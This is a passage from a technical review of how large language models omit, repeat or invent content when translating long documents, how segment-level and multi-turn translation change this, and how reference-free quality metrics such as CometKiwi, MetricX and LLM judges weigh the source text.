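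Repetition is the best sign of this problem in long translations, since each repeat of a passage makes the next more likely. *Doc2FRC* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) still lists repeated phrases and a gradual loss of quality among the main problems of one-pass translation with LLMs. The formula also implies a mechanism for fluent invention, such as a protest that grows over several paragraphs, but none of these studies measured how often this happens in a long translation.

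### Too few long examples

A model learns to translate long documents from human translations of whole documents, which are rare in parallel text. Kim, Sker and Kim (2026), in *Enhancing Document-Level Machine Translation via Filtered Synthetic Corpora and Two-Stage LLM Adaptation*, counted 10,639 English-German documents in News Commentary, a widely used collection of translated articles. The same collection has about 399,000 English-German sentence pairs, so the average article provides dozens of examples of translating a sentence but only one of translating a whole document.

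Token positions are just as unevenly represented in training texts. Only long texts have a thousandth token, so a model is trained much less on later positions. Peng and colleagues trained two versions of NLLB on pieces of the same talks, one with mostly medium-length pieces and the other with a more even mix of lengths up to 1,024 tokens. The even mix raised BLEU by 12.2 points at 1,024 tokens but lowered it slightly at 512. The researchers also renumbered the positions in training so that all of them appeared equally often. This helped NLLB but made almost no difference to TowerBase, which mainly encodes the distances between tokens rather than their absolute positions. Neither change eliminated the effect of length on translation quality.

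Ramos and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that training matters. They collected complete translated documents, including news, TED talks, parliamentary debates and Chinese novels, and further trained three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on them. They then had the models translate TED talks in one pass. The brevity penalties before and after training, averaged over six language pairs in each direction, were as follows.

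| Model | From English, before | From English, after | Into English, before | Into English, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
| EuroLLM-9B | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 |

A single text with a brevity penalty of 0.21 would be about 40% as long as its reference. TowerInstruct's context window holds 32,768 tokens, which is ample for most talks, and the further training didn't enlarge it. The short translations must therefore have come mainly from the model's earlier translation training, which had focused on short texts.

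In *Doc2FRC*, Wang and colleagues address the mismatch by cutting every document into pieces of 256 to 512 tokens, both in training and in use, so the model only processes familiar lengths. This worked better for 7-billion-parameter models than training on whole documents. A lack of suitable training is therefore the best-supported cause for small models. It is harder to say how much of that lack remains in the largest models, since their developers rarely publish the lengths of their training texts.

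### Stopping too early

A model stops translating when it outputs an end token, and it learns when to do this from its training examples. If most of those examples are one sentence long, the end token becomes more likely after every full stop. To finish a document of 200 sentences, the model has to continue past the first 199. If it had a 1% chance of stopping after each one, it would have only a 14% chance of reaching the end.

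The low brevity penalties in the table fit this explanation, and so does their recovery after training on whole documents. But they measure only length, so they can't show where text is missing. A translation that breaks off halfway and one that skips every other sentence get the same penalty.

Normal length does not prove that a translation covers the source either. On Chinese web novels, Ramos and colleagues found a brevity penalty of 1.00 for TowerInstruct even before the additional training, so its English was on average not too short. Yet its BLEU score was only 7.3, rising to 37.6 after training, so much of the untrained model's output was evidently not a good translation. On the TED talks, training also restored EuroLLM's length more fully than its quality. When translating from English, it had a document-level COMET score of 61.7 after training, well below TowerInstruct's 74.4.

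Hard limits on output length can cause the same kind of omission. In *When Do Agents Help?*, a model had to reproduce a complete English translation while matching it with a Buddhist text in Pāli. One request for a whole text used up the entire output limit of 65,536 tokens. A translation that hits such a limit breaks off even if the model would have continued. The paper also cites earlier work on a softer limit, which reports that a model can reliably write only about as much as the examples it was fine-tuned on.

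### Turning into a summary

A translation can also lose content gradually, as the model merges several source sentences into one and drops details. A plausible explanation is that chat models have seen many long documents followed by short answers. Once the model begins to condense, the condensed text becomes part of the preceding output, y₍<t₎, and more summary is a natural continuation.

The evidence is thin. EuroLLM's behaviour on the Chinese novel is a clear example, but the text was so long that the model had almost no room left. The drift is also hard to measure. If one English sentence covers the main points of three Chinese ones, an alignment program may match all three to it and count none of the lost detail as an omission.

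Summaries may also contain invented claims. *MGAL* reports that models summarizing long documents made claims about trends and policy changes that the documents didn't support. These were ordinary summaries, but a translation that turns into a summary could carry the same risk.

### More evidence for omission than for invention

The evidence that long inputs cause omission is clearly stronger than the evidence that they cause invention. Much of it comes from comparing lengths, since a translation half as long as its reference has almost certainly left something out. There is also good evidence that long inputs cause repetition, at least in older and smaller models. Repetition counts as hallucination in the broad sense, but readers can easily recognise it.

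Fluent invented content is the more dangerous kind, but there is little direct evidence that it becomes more frequent as texts get longer. The null-alignment ratio counts inventions and omissions together, and the brevity penalty can't detect inventions. BLEU and COMET scores fall when a translation contains inventions, but they also fall for many other reasons.

Human annotation could fill this gap. If long one-pass translations had separate labels for additions and omissions, as the WMT 2024 outputs used in *Scaling Unsupervised Word Alignment to Documents via Structural Constraints* do, researchers could use the labels' positions to check whether additions become more common towards the end.

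### Larger and newer models

The results for large models show no collapse like the one NLLB suffered within a page. On the TED talks, Ramos and colleagues measured brevity penalties of 0.97 from English and 0.89 into English for OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) without additional training. Qwen2.5-72B scored 0.93 in both directions. The values below 1 could mean that some content was missing or that the models used more concise wording.

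At WMT25, human raters gave the two long literary chapters some of the highest scores in the test. Kocmi and colleagues list the best system's results by type of text for 12 languages, and in 11 of them the literary score was the highest, reaching 98.4 out of 100 for Japanese and 98.3 for Chinese. In Maasai the literary score was also the highest, but it was only 17.5. The raters saw the source beside the translation, so a missing paragraph should have lowered the score. They also rated mainly passages that the systems had translated differently, which probably included any passage that one system left out.

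This is encouraging, but it doesn't test one-pass translation alone. Some of the best systems came from participants, who could split the documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best system overall, translated nearly all of the data in one pass, but the exceptions could include the long chapters. The organisers also chose especially difficult texts for news, speech and social media, but not for literature. One-pass translation failed much more often among the open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3 translated 57.2% of the data in one pass, and Aya Expanse 32B 54.9%.

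Gemini also had reasoning switched on, so it wrote intermediate text before its answer. It produced 16.4 million tokens, nearly five times as many as GPT-4.1. Intermediate text could partly make up for the missing record of finished sentences, because a model could first list the source's paragraphs, and that list would then be part of y₍<t₎. The WMT25 results don't show whether Gemini did this.

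Results from 2026 also favour large models. For *Doc2FRC*, Wang and colleagues had several models translate whole TED talks and pairs of novel chapters. On the talks translated from English, an LLM judge gave 94.7 points to GPT-4.1, 94.8 to Gemini 2.5 Pro, 92.2 to DeepSeek-V3.2 and 61.2 to the small Qwen2.5-7B. These scores reflect overall quality, and a better translator would score higher on short texts too, so they aren't evidence that the models translated everything. *MGAL* also reports strong translation results for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

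Cohere tested its own North Small Translate model on a longer input. Kocmi and colleagues joined the two WMT25 chapters into one document of about 9,900 words and requested a single-pass translation into each of nine languages. They compared the output with human translations in 85 segments and averaged the scores. Their model came second to the translation service DeepL. The test shows that a current model can produce a usable translation of almost 10,000 words, but one document and an average score can't show how often a model omits a paragraph.

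*What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* (2026), a study of literary translation, is more pessimistic. It limits documents to about 2,000 words, partly on the grounds that even strong proprietary models omit significant content from very long ones, a claim for which it cites a 2025 paper by Kocmi and others. But the shares of one-pass translation that Kocmi and colleagues published for WMT25 are not omission rates, because a model could also fail at one-pass translation by losing paragraph breaks.

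For the best models of 2025, the problem had shrunk a great deal at the length of an article or a chapter, but there is much less evidence for texts beyond about 10,000 words. Neither the WMT25 results nor those in *Doc2FRC* include Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon or GPT-6.1 Sol, three newer models cited in *Hy-MT3*, a translation paper from November 2026.

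## What segment-level translation fixes and what it costs

Segment-level translation has the same model translate less text at a time. The model can still misread a sentence or add to it, but an error can spread through less text, and some errors become easy to find.

### How segments contain an error

In segment-level translation, each reply corresponds to a known segment of the source. If the reply for the second sentence of the bridge notice is empty, the script that collects the replies can detect this and request the translation again. In one-pass translation, the same omission leaves no visible gap. Translating by segment also limits how far an invention can spread. If the model adds a protest to the first sentence, the protest ends with that reply, because the next prompt contains only the sentence about the crack.

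Early stopping shows how much this can matter. Take again a model with a 1% chance of stopping after every sentence. In a piece of m sentences, the last one appears only if the model has continued m − 1 times, and the expected share of the piece that it translates is

(1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99ᵐ⁻¹) / m = (1 − 0.99ᵐ) / (0.01 × m)

This gives 43% for a 200-sentence document translated in one piece, and 96% for the same document split into twenty pieces of ten sentences. The risk per sentence is the same in both cases, but a premature stop in a short piece cuts off fewer sentences. If the risk also grows with length, as it seems to in small models, the gap is wider.

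For *Doc2FRC*, Wang and colleagues had two small models translate TED talks whole and in chunks of 256 to 512 tokens. Without additional training, chunking raised TowerInstruct-Mistral-7B's BLEU score from 6.5 to 32.2 and Qwen2.5-7B's from 25.9 to 30.0 when translating from English, but made no real difference to Qwen when translating into English (35.5 and 35.4). Training TowerInstruct on whole documents helped, but its repetition rate on whole talks was still 13.6%, compared with 1.1% for a version trained and used on chunks.

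The risks of whole-document translation remain within each segment. A translation of a ten-sentence paragraph can omit one sentence and still look complete. Smaller segments make such omissions easier to notice, but they also give the model less of the surrounding text.

### Pronouns, terms and connections

Translating segments in isolation leaves the model without the context to determine the German pronoun in "It will reopen in May", and it may also translate the same term differently across segments. Suppose a technical term occurs in ten segments and the model has a 90% chance of choosing the usual translation each time. If the choices are independent, the chance of getting the usual translation in all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. In one-pass translation, the first choice stays in the model's context and makes the same choice more likely later.

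Dong, Lyu and colleagues (2025) give an example of the trade-off in *Two Intermediate Translations Are Better Than One*. A Chinese text compares competition to a treadmill. The sentence-by-sentence English translation uses "running machine" in the first sentence and "treadmill" in the next two. The one-pass translation uses only "treadmill" and starts the third sentence with "But", which makes the contrast with the second clear. However, it omits "into new territory" at the end. The one-pass prompt marked every sentence with a number, so numbering evidently doesn't stop a model from losing part of a sentence.

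The researchers compared both methods on Chinese-to-English news commentary, using Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, without additional training:

| Measure | Sentence by sentence | One pass |
|---|---|---|
| Document-level COMET | 82.18 | 83.60 |
| Similarity of neighbouring sentences | 54.98 | 56.21 |
| Consistency of repeated words | 46.32 | 50.00 |
| ALTI+ | 59.32 | 58.66 |

ALTI+ estimates how strongly the output depends on the source, and a low value is a warning sign of hallucination or omission. Sentence-level translation did better on only this one of the four measures, and the difference is small. The difference was larger when averaged over ten translation directions, with 42.57 for sentences and 40.04 for one pass. After separate training for each method, the averages were almost equal, at 42.94 and 42.99. Much of the advantage of short segments may therefore come from a lack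 of training on long ones.

### Segments with context

The simplest remedy is to add context to each segment's prompt, either the earlier source text alone or that text with its translation. For "It will reopen in May", the English context shows that "it" is a bridge. Only the German context shows whether the model has used *die Brücke* or *der Übergang*, which is masculine and would need *Er*. But the German context also passes on mistakes. If the model has added a protest to the first sentence, that protest appears in the next prompt and can carry over into later translations.

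Wang and colleagues used source-only context by default. Without additional training, adding the previous chunk hardly changed BLEU scores for translation from English, from 30.0 to 29.8 for Qwen and from 32.2 to 31.6 for TowerInstruct. For translation into English, it raised TowerInstruct's score by about three points but did not raise Qwen's. A chunk of several hundred tokens already contains the nouns that most of its pronouns refer to, so context would probably help more when translating single sentences.

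Terms are harder to keep consistent, because they can recur many pages apart. If a word occurs K times, Wang and colleagues calculate its consistency as

C = (number of times it has its most frequent translation) / K

and average this over all repeated words, giving more weight to frequent ones. A word with the translations "running machine", "treadmill" and "treadmill" scores 2/3. Models trained with access to the whole document were more consistent than those trained with only one or two earlier chunks, even where the latter had better overall scores.

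### The whole source first, then one paragraph per turn

In a multi-turn conversation, a model can see the whole document and still translate it one piece at a time. In *Source-primed Multi-turn Conversation Helps Large Language Models Translate Documents*, Hu, Vamvas and Sennrich (2025) first show the model the full source text, then send one paragraph per turn for it to translate. The earlier turns stay in the conversation, so the model has its own previous translations as well as the source text still to come.

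The method also saves computation. Each turn adds text only at the end of the conversation and leaves the earlier text unchanged, so software can store the results of processing that text and reuse them instead of having the model process the document again for every paragraph.

Hu and colleagues tested four designs on the WMT 2024 texts in 11 translation directions. These are the document-level BLEU scores when the prompts contained no sample translations:

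| Design | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass | 20.83 | 20.68 | 31.98 |
| Isolated segments | 18.72 | 21.65 | 31.82 |
| One paragraph per turn | 20.37 | 22.85 | 31.74 |
| Whole source first, then one paragraph per turn | 21.46 | 23.22 | 32.51 |

Showing the source first gave the best result for all three models, though GPT-4o-mini gained only half a point over one-pass translation. Without the source at the start, the conversation scored below one-pass translation for two of the models. COMET scores rose from 70.4 with isolated segments to 74.2 for Qwen, and from 83.0 to 84.4 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers did not compute COMET for one-pass translation.

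The evidence on omission comes from the ten longest documents, where one-pass translations had clearly fewer tokens than the human references. Segment-level and multi-turn translation both reduced the gap, which fits the idea that asking for each paragraph separately prevents large omissions. But invented passages also add tokens, so they can make a translation look more complete than it is. Nobody rated the translations by hand, and all three models were small.

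The benefit of context also depended on the text. With sample translations in the prompts for both methods, Llama scored 4.2 BLEU points higher with the conversation than with isolated segments on Czech school exercises, whose short segments are often ambiguous by themselves. On social media posts, it scored 2.0 points lower with the conversation. Unrelated earlier posts may distract a model more than they help it, though the experiment didn't test this explanation.

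### Chapters with a summary and a glossary

A book may be too long to fit in one conversation. A common solution is to translate it chapter by chapter and begin each prompt with a short summary of the story so far and a glossary of names and terms. The model can use the summary to work out who "she" is when a chapter opens in the middle of a scene, and the glossary to keep the translation of a term consistent across hundreds of pages.

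Both aids can also spread errors. A wrong glossary entry repeats the same mistake throughout the book. If a model wrote the summary and invented a detail, that detail can end up in a translated chapter even though the source chapter doesn't contain it. Chapters are also long enough for all the problems of one-pass translation to return. A chapter that fits within the output limit in one language may exceed it in another.

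There is little evidence on how much such aids help. Wang and colleagues tested two systems, GRAFT and DELTA, that translate step by step and retrieve earlier context from a memory. On English news features, with GPT-4.1-mini as the underlying model, the memory brought no measurable advantage over translating the whole document in one pass. GRAFT scored 44.8 BLEU and DELTA 44.5, compared with 44.7 for the single pass.

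Translating in chunks also lets a script repair a failed request without starting over. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (Yu, 2026) describes a working system that sends each chunk with a glossary and the previous chunk's translation. The system rejects a reply that is empty, hits the length limit, or mostly repeats the source. It keeps the finished chunks and resends the failed one, to a different model if necessary.

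The system also checks for omissions in chunks with at least 400 characters and four paragraphs or similar blocks. It rejects a translation only if fewer than 70% of the paragraphs remain and the translation has less than 15% as many characters as the source. If a German translation keeps only five of ten equally long paragraphs, the check accepts it because the text is still about half as long as the source. The length threshold probably has to be low because a complete Chinese translation has far fewer characters than its English source. Yu describes the thresholds as a response to past incidents, and the check is suited to catching a reply that contains little more than the last paragraph.

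Repairs can cause omissions too. An early version of the system tried to keep every finished sentence when a connection broke. Sometimes it matched a saved sentence to the wrong place in the source and resumed after a sentence it had never translated, yet the translation still read smoothly. Yu therefore restricted the method to cases where complete paragraphs show where the text belongs. The 38 published tests check that the recovery rules work as written, but they don't measure how often models omit text or how good the translations are.

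### A whole-document draft, refined by segment

Drafting the whole document and then revising it in small pieces combines both approaches. *What Does LLM Refinement Actually Improve?* compares such combinations for nine models on literary texts in seven language pairs. Each model first translated the texts as segments of 20 to 50 words, as paragraphs of about 200 words, and as documents of up to about 2,000 words. An LLM judge scored the results from 0 to 100 without a reference. The table shows five of the nine models.

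| Model | Segments, judge | Segments, BLEU | Paragraphs, judge | Documents, judge | Documents, BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 83.4 | 34.5 | 84.7 | 90.0 | 35.9 |
| GPT-4o | 81.1 | 38.2 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 37.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 80.5 | 35.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 | 36.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 68.3 | 33.4 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 47.9 | 29.5 | 60.7 | 64.8 | 30.4 |

The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, preferred whole-document translation to segment-level translation for all nine models. It used a prompting scheme from *Same evaluation, more tokens* (2025), which reports that, without the scheme, LLM judges find fewer errors when they rate a whole document at once. The study included BLEU partly to check for omissions and other large losses of content. With whole-document translation, BLEU rose for five models and fell for four, by one point at most, so translating the whole document at once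 probably caused few large omissions at this length.

To refine its draft, each model received the full source, the full draft and one segment of that draft, and returned an improved version of the segment. After four rounds, the judge's score had risen by 2.0 points for GPT-5.2, 3.6 for DeepSeek-V3 and 7.0 for Qwen2.5-72B. Refining by segment typically changed 25 to 40% of the tokens. When refining the whole document at once, most models changed less than 5%, and the gains were usually smaller or less stable.

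Most of the gain from refinement was in style, fluency and terminology. Professional translators rated the drafts and refined versions of four models, more than a million translated words in all. Refinement raised every model's overall score, but accuracy fell by 2.3 points for Qwen3-235B, 1.2 for GPT-5.2 and 0.6 for DeepSeek-V3. Accuracy rose only for GPT-OSS-120B, the weakest of the four, by 3.0 points. In a smaller comparison, however, translators who saw DeepSeek-V3's draft and refined version side by side preferred the refined one for accuracy in 50% of cases and the draft in 16%. Nearly all of that advantage came from Spanish, while for German the two were about even.

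The study also calculated how probable DeepSeek-V3 considered its own translations before and after refinement. Using the average logarithm of the probability per token, it computed

s(y) = (1/n) × log P(y)  and  s(y | x) = (1/n) × log P(y | x)

where n is the number of tokens in the translation y, and x is the source. After four rounds of refinement by segment, s(y) had risen by 0.057 and s(y | x) had fallen by 0.175. The refined translation was more probable as a text in the target language but less probable as a translation of its source.

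Refining by segment is also poorly suited to restoring omissions. If the German draft lacks the sentence about the crack, it has no segment for that sentence. The model could detect the omission using the full source, but it must return only the revised segment, which corresponds to a different sentence.

Dong and colleagues address this by making two drafts, one sentence by sentence and one in a single pass, and training a model to combine them. In the treadmill example, the combined version uses "treadmill" throughout and restores "into new territory". Averaged over ten translation directions, the combined translations by Llama 3 8B scored 43.53 on ALTI+, higher than either draft. The model trained to translate directly in one pass scored 42.99, so the gain from a second draft was modest.

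### The case for one pass

Sentence-level translation can also lose content because it lacks context. *Fine-Grained and Multi-Dimensional Metrics for Document-Level Machine Translation* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that translating a document in one pass generally beat translating it in pieces and joining the results. The study tested five small models (Mistral-7B and four versions of Vicuna) on translation between English and both Chinese and German. Translating three sentences at a time, one Vicuna model rendered the province name Hunan correctly in some places but as "Lake South" and "Lake" in others. Another left part of a shop's terms of sale untranslated.

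GPT-4 judged the translations. From English into Chinese, it rated the one-pass versions more fluent for all five models and found fewer content errors in them for four. Vicuna-7B, for example, averaged 4.40 content errors per document when translating in one pass and 4.97 when translating in pieces. BLEU scores were mostly higher for the translations done in pieces, which Sun and colleagues regard as a failure of BLEU.

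The documents averaged 225 tokens, well under a page. The researchers excluded the roughly 2% that exceeded 2,048 tokens when combined with their translations. At this length, a model can benefit from context without producing an output long enough to cause serious problems. The result therefore doesn't contradict the length gap that Hu and colleagues found in their longest documents.

The judging method also limits what the result shows about hallucination. GPT-4 rated fluency from the translation alone, so a well-written invention couldn't lower that score. For content errors, it compared the translation with a human reference, which can reveal omissions and additions. But the score was the number of errors listed, so a missing paragraph could count as much as one wrong word. Human evaluators agreed with about 95% of GPT-4's assessments, but they were asked whether they agreed with its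 verdict, and someone checking a list of errors can easily overlook one that isn't on it.

One of the one-pass translations from German repeated a wrong token many times near the end. Vicuna-7B-16K's BLEU score over the pooled documents was 16.6 when it translated in one pass and 30.6 when it translated in pieces. When Sun and colleagues scored each document separately and took the mean, the scores were almost equal, at 28.7 and 28.9. They present the low pooled score as an example of BLEU's oversensitivity. That is reasonable for comparing average quality, but a reader of the document with the repeated token would still have received a broken translation.

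### Hallucination within segments

A segment prompt that contains other text gives the model more material to copy from. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Do LLMs Truly Benefit from Longer Context in Automatic Post-Editing?*, studied this in post-editing, where a model improves an existing draft translation. Four models edited Korean translations of English segments from 59 documents. They received only the segment and its draft in one condition. In the other, they also received the full source document and its full translation, with instructions never to copy from them.

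Some of the output was copied anyway. For the headline "A final push for female equality", the translation without context was an accurate Korean headline. The translation with context added statements from elsewhere in the document, that the World Bank wanted to shorten the time needed to reach equality and was preparing to announce a strategy for 2030. COMET still scored such outputs around 0.78, while the models' averages were mostly between 0.8 and 0.9.

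The researchers found these cases using the translation edit rate, which is the number of edits needed to turn an output into a comparison text, as a percentage of that text's length. Nearly all the outputs they inspected with a rate above 100, meaning more edits than the comparison text has words, contained fluent but irrelevant phrases. Llama 3 8B produced outputs above 100 much more often when the prompt included the document. This model is a harsh test case because it doesn't officially support Korean and its context window holds only about 8,000 tokens. But Qwen2.5-32B, which supports Korean and has a much larger window, also became unstable, and its average reply grew from 67 to 192 tokens.

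GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini were much more robust, though the extra context helped them little. Three professional translators ranked GPT-4o-mini's edits of 886 segments alongside human versions. The model's average rank was 2.22 with the document and 2.39 without it, where 1 is best, and the difference wasn't statistically significant. Including the document increased the average prompt from 231 to 15,632 tokens and made the cost about 44 times as high. The model had to process the same document again for each of its roughly 135 segments.

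This test covered post-editing, not translation, and only one language pair, but it shows that an output limited to one headline can contain invented sentences. These sentences are hard to classify because the document supports them but the headline doesn't. Once the segments are joined, they appear as repetitions in the wrong place.

Translating short segments can cause a different kind of addition. *On the Implications of Verbose LLM Outputs* (Briakou, Liu and colleagues, 2024) examined translations by eight LLMs in the WMT 2024 data. Some models added comments or offered several translations, mainly when a short segment gave too little context to choose between them. Of the outputs with commentary, 83% contained alternative translations, most of them from Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-4 and Aya 23 produced almost none.

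Offering alternative translations of an ambiguous sentence is sensible and might be welcome in a chat, but a script that joins the replies puts the alternatives and comments into the finished document. Briakou and colleagues also found refusals to translate web addresses, emojis and code. In a whole document, a model could copy an address along with the sentence around it, but in segment-level translation the address may be the entire prompt. They report that telling the model to output only the translation worked quite well. These models are old, but a script should still check short replies, since a sentence of commentary can easily be mistaken for part of the translation.

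### How long a segment should be

Even for texts of about ten sentences, the segment length that scores best depends on the metric. Tsolakis, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The MaTOS Pipeline for the Translation of Scientific Abstracts*, had EuroLLM-9B translate abstracts between English and French as single sentences, groups of three sentences and whole abstracts. For English abstracts from all disciplines, CometKiwi scores were slightly higher for single sentences and groups of three (both 85.7) than for whole abstracts (85.2). Scores from GEMBA-MQM, an LLM judge that lists errors, were clearly better for whole abstracts (−3.9) than for groups of three (−4.9) or single sentences (−6.3). CometKiwi scored short aligned passages, so it couldn't detect inconsistent terms across an abstract, while GEMBA-MQM was given the complete translation.

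The French text was 1.42 times as long as the English when the model translated sentence by sentence, and 1.36 times as long when it translated whole abstracts. Either the sentence-by-sentence translations contained additions or wordier phrasing, or the whole-abstract translations were more concise or incomplete; the ratios don't show which. The researchers checked the errors in ten abstracts by hand. They found two omissions when the model translated three sentences at a time, and none when it translated single sentences or when it translated whole abstracts without a sample translation in the prompt. Ten abstracts are far too few to compare omission rates. The researchers chose whole abstracts for their system and plan to split only very long ones.

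For somewhat longer segments, the exact size seems to matter little if the model is suitably trained. Wang and colleagues trained TowerInstruct on chunks of up to 256 tokens, 256 to 512, and 512 to 768. On talks translated from English, the BLEU scores were 39.4, 39.6 and 39.7, respectively. Into English, the smallest chunks scored 59.1, and the two larger sizes scored 61.8 and 61.7. The into-English scores may be unreliable, because they are well above the 49.7 of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model. Some of the test talks, or their English originals, may have been in the training data.

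For small open-weight models, chunks of a few hundred tokens are therefore a reasonable choice, with some earlier source text included where pronouns or terms depend on it. Chunks should end at paragraph breaks where possible, and a very short remainder is better joined to the previous chunk. For strong models, splitting a text of up to about 2,000 words into sentences probably harms quality more than it helps by reducing omissions. For longer texts, a good compromise is to show the model the whole source first and then translate paragraph by paragraph, because a missing reply is still visible. The decline that Wang and colleagues found on a Chinese novel is a reason to keep pieces well below 4,000 tokens with similar models.

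These studies don't establish the best segment size for texts of 10,000 words or more, or for the leading models of late 2026. They also provide little evidence about hallucination specifically. None of them had people count omissions and invented content separately in the same long document, translated both in a single pass and in segments of several sizes.

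## What reference-free quality estimation measures

Fluent but invented text can lower a reference-free score only if the scorer compares the translation with the source. CometKiwi, MetricX and LLM judges all take the source as input, but a scorer can still give it little weight.

### CometKiwi

Rei, Treviso and colleagues (2022) describe the design in *CometKiwi*, their entry to a WMT competition for quality estimation. The system joins the source sentence and its translation into one sequence of tokens. An encoder, a network already trained on ordinary text in many languages, turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers. Attention lets each vector draw on all the other tokens in both languages. The vector for *Protest* in a German version of the bridge notice can therefore reflect that the English mentions no protest.

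The encoder works in layers, and each layer ℓ produces its own set of vectors, Hₗ. CometKiwi combines the sets from all L layers and the initial one into a weighted sum:

H = λ × (β₀H₀ + β₁H₁ + … + β_L H_L)

Training determines λ and the weights β, which add up to 1. CometKiwi uses only one vector from H, that of a special token at the start of the sequence, and a small two-layer network turns it into the score. This vector must therefore contain all the information the score uses about how well the two sentences match.

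Training reduced the squared error ½(y − ŷ)², where y is a human rating and ŷ the model's prediction. Rei and colleagues first trained the model on 657,000 translations in 24 language pairs from WMT 2017 to 2019, each with a reference and a direct assessment, a single quality score from 0 to 100. They then continued training without references on a smaller quality estimation dataset and, for some versions, on MQM scores. Because these ratings are for overall quality, the training doesn't separate faithfulness from fluency.

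In the team's own test on 12 language pairs, six such models combined had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with human ratings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation ranged from 0.38 for English into Japanese to 0.87 for Romanian into English. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (Rei, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger version that improved the correlation by up to 0.10. Many researchers still use a single 2022 model, which gives scores between 0 and 1.

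Some later papers, such as *An Explainable Approach to Document-level Translation Evaluation with Topic Modeling* (Lee, Kim and Yoo, 2026), describe CometKiwi as modeling the similarity between the embeddings, or vectors, of the source and the translation. That description better fits the older COMET-QE, which encodes the two sentences separately and reduces each to one vector before comparing them. A small detail such as a weekday can get lost in that reduction. CometKiwi encodes the two sentences together, so it can compare them word by word, although nothing in its training forces it to.

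### MetricX without a reference

Google's MetricX predicts an MQM penalty, so 0 is a perfect score and 25 a very bad one. Juraska, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) trained MetricX-24 to score a translation against the source, a reference or both.

*MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, by Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025), describes the successor, MetricX-25, which builds on the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3, an open-weight Google language model. The researchers converted Gemma 3 from a text generator into an encoder. The input also includes the names of the two languages and the type of score wanted. MetricX-25 averages the vectors of all tokens, instead of using one token's vector as CometKiwi does, and turns the average into a number.

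The model first learned from direct assessments collected at WMT between 2015 and 2023, mostly from non-expert raters. It then learned from a mixture of these assessments and MQM scores.

A reference improves MetricX-25 very little. Juraska and colleagues tested how often it agreed with human raters on which of two English-German translations from WMT 2024 was better, or that the two were tied. It agreed 54.8% of the time without a reference and 55.5% with one. The small difference could mean that the source already supplies nearly everything the reference would add, or that the score depends mainly on the translation itself.

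### LLM judges

A GEMBA prompt names the languages, includes the source and the translation, and asks for a score or a list of errors. The language model acting as judge needs no training on human ratings because it can use its general knowledge of languages and translation.

AutoMQM prompts the model to mark each error and give its category and severity. A script then adds up the MQM penalties. If the German notice says that the bridge closed *nach einem Protest* ("after a protest"), the model should mark these three words as a major addition, for a penalty of 5. If it misses them, the penalty is 0, the same as for a flawless translation.

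Developers can also train a judge for this task. For *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, Juraska and colleagues trained the 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on errors that experts had marked at WMT. Their model, GemSpanEval, copies out each faulty passage, or the source passage in the case of an omission. Because a short passage may occur several times in a text, the model adds neighbouring words to identify the right occurrence. The competition they entered scored only errors marked in the translation, so a system could do well without detecting omissions.

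*Penalizing Length* (2025), a study of bias in quality estimation, tests both a fine-tuned judge (a version of Gemini 2.0 trained for AutoMQM) and a judge that relies on a prompt alone (Gemini 2.5 Pro). It also tests CometKiwi and MetricX-24, so all these designs were still in use in late 2025.

### Missing, neglected and truncated sources

A simple experiment can show how much a score depends on the source. Take a translation y with its source x, replace the source with an unrelated text x′, and compute the difference

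Δ = q(x, y) − q(x′, y)

If a scorer never receives the source, Δ is always 0. One example is the average log-probability of a translation as target-language text, which the refinement study calculated for DeepSeek-V3. This score measures only fluency, and training cannot make it detect a plausible invention.

If a scorer receives the whole source but gives it little weight, Δ is usually small. The scorer could learn to use the source better, because the information it needs is already in the input.

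A third possibility is that the scorer receives only part of the source, for example because the text exceeds its input limit. Even if it compares the visible part well, Δ is exactly 0 whenever x and x′ differ only in the part that was cut off. Ordinary single sentences fit within the limits of all these scorers, so for such sentences the main concern is that the scorer gives the source too little weight.

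### Good predictions from the translation alone

A model trained on human ratings can learn to neglect the source because fluency often predicts the rating. Suppose a rating is the sum of fluency F and agreement with the source A, and the two vary independently. The correlation between fluency alone and the rating is then

√(Var(F) / (Var(F) + Var(A)))

where Var is the variance, a measure of how much a value differs from one translation to another. If nearly all the translations are faithful, agreement varies little. With a Var(A) one quarter as large as Var(F), fluency alone has a correlation of 0.89 with the rating. With a Var(A) four times as large, the correlation is only 0.45.

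Sun, Guzmán and Specia reported in *Are we Estimating or Guesstimating Translation Quality?* (2020) that estimators could do well on the datasets of the time when given only the source or only the translation. The human ratings in those datasets were also heavily skewed towards good scores. Researchers then created MLQE-PE, a dataset with more varied topics and languages, partly to reduce the problem.

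Behnke, Fomicheva and Specia found that the problem persisted there (*Bias Mitigation in Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, 2022). They trained MonoTransQuest, the best design in the 2020 WMT competition, on sources and translations together, then tested it on translations alone. The table shows the correlations with direct assessments, including those for two modified versions of the training.

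| Training | English-German, both texts | English-German, translation only | English-Chinese, both texts | English-Chinese, translation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.37 |
| With mismatched sentence pairs | 0.42 | −0.08 | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| With a penalty for relying on the translation | 0.21 | −0.09 | 0.39 | 0.05 |

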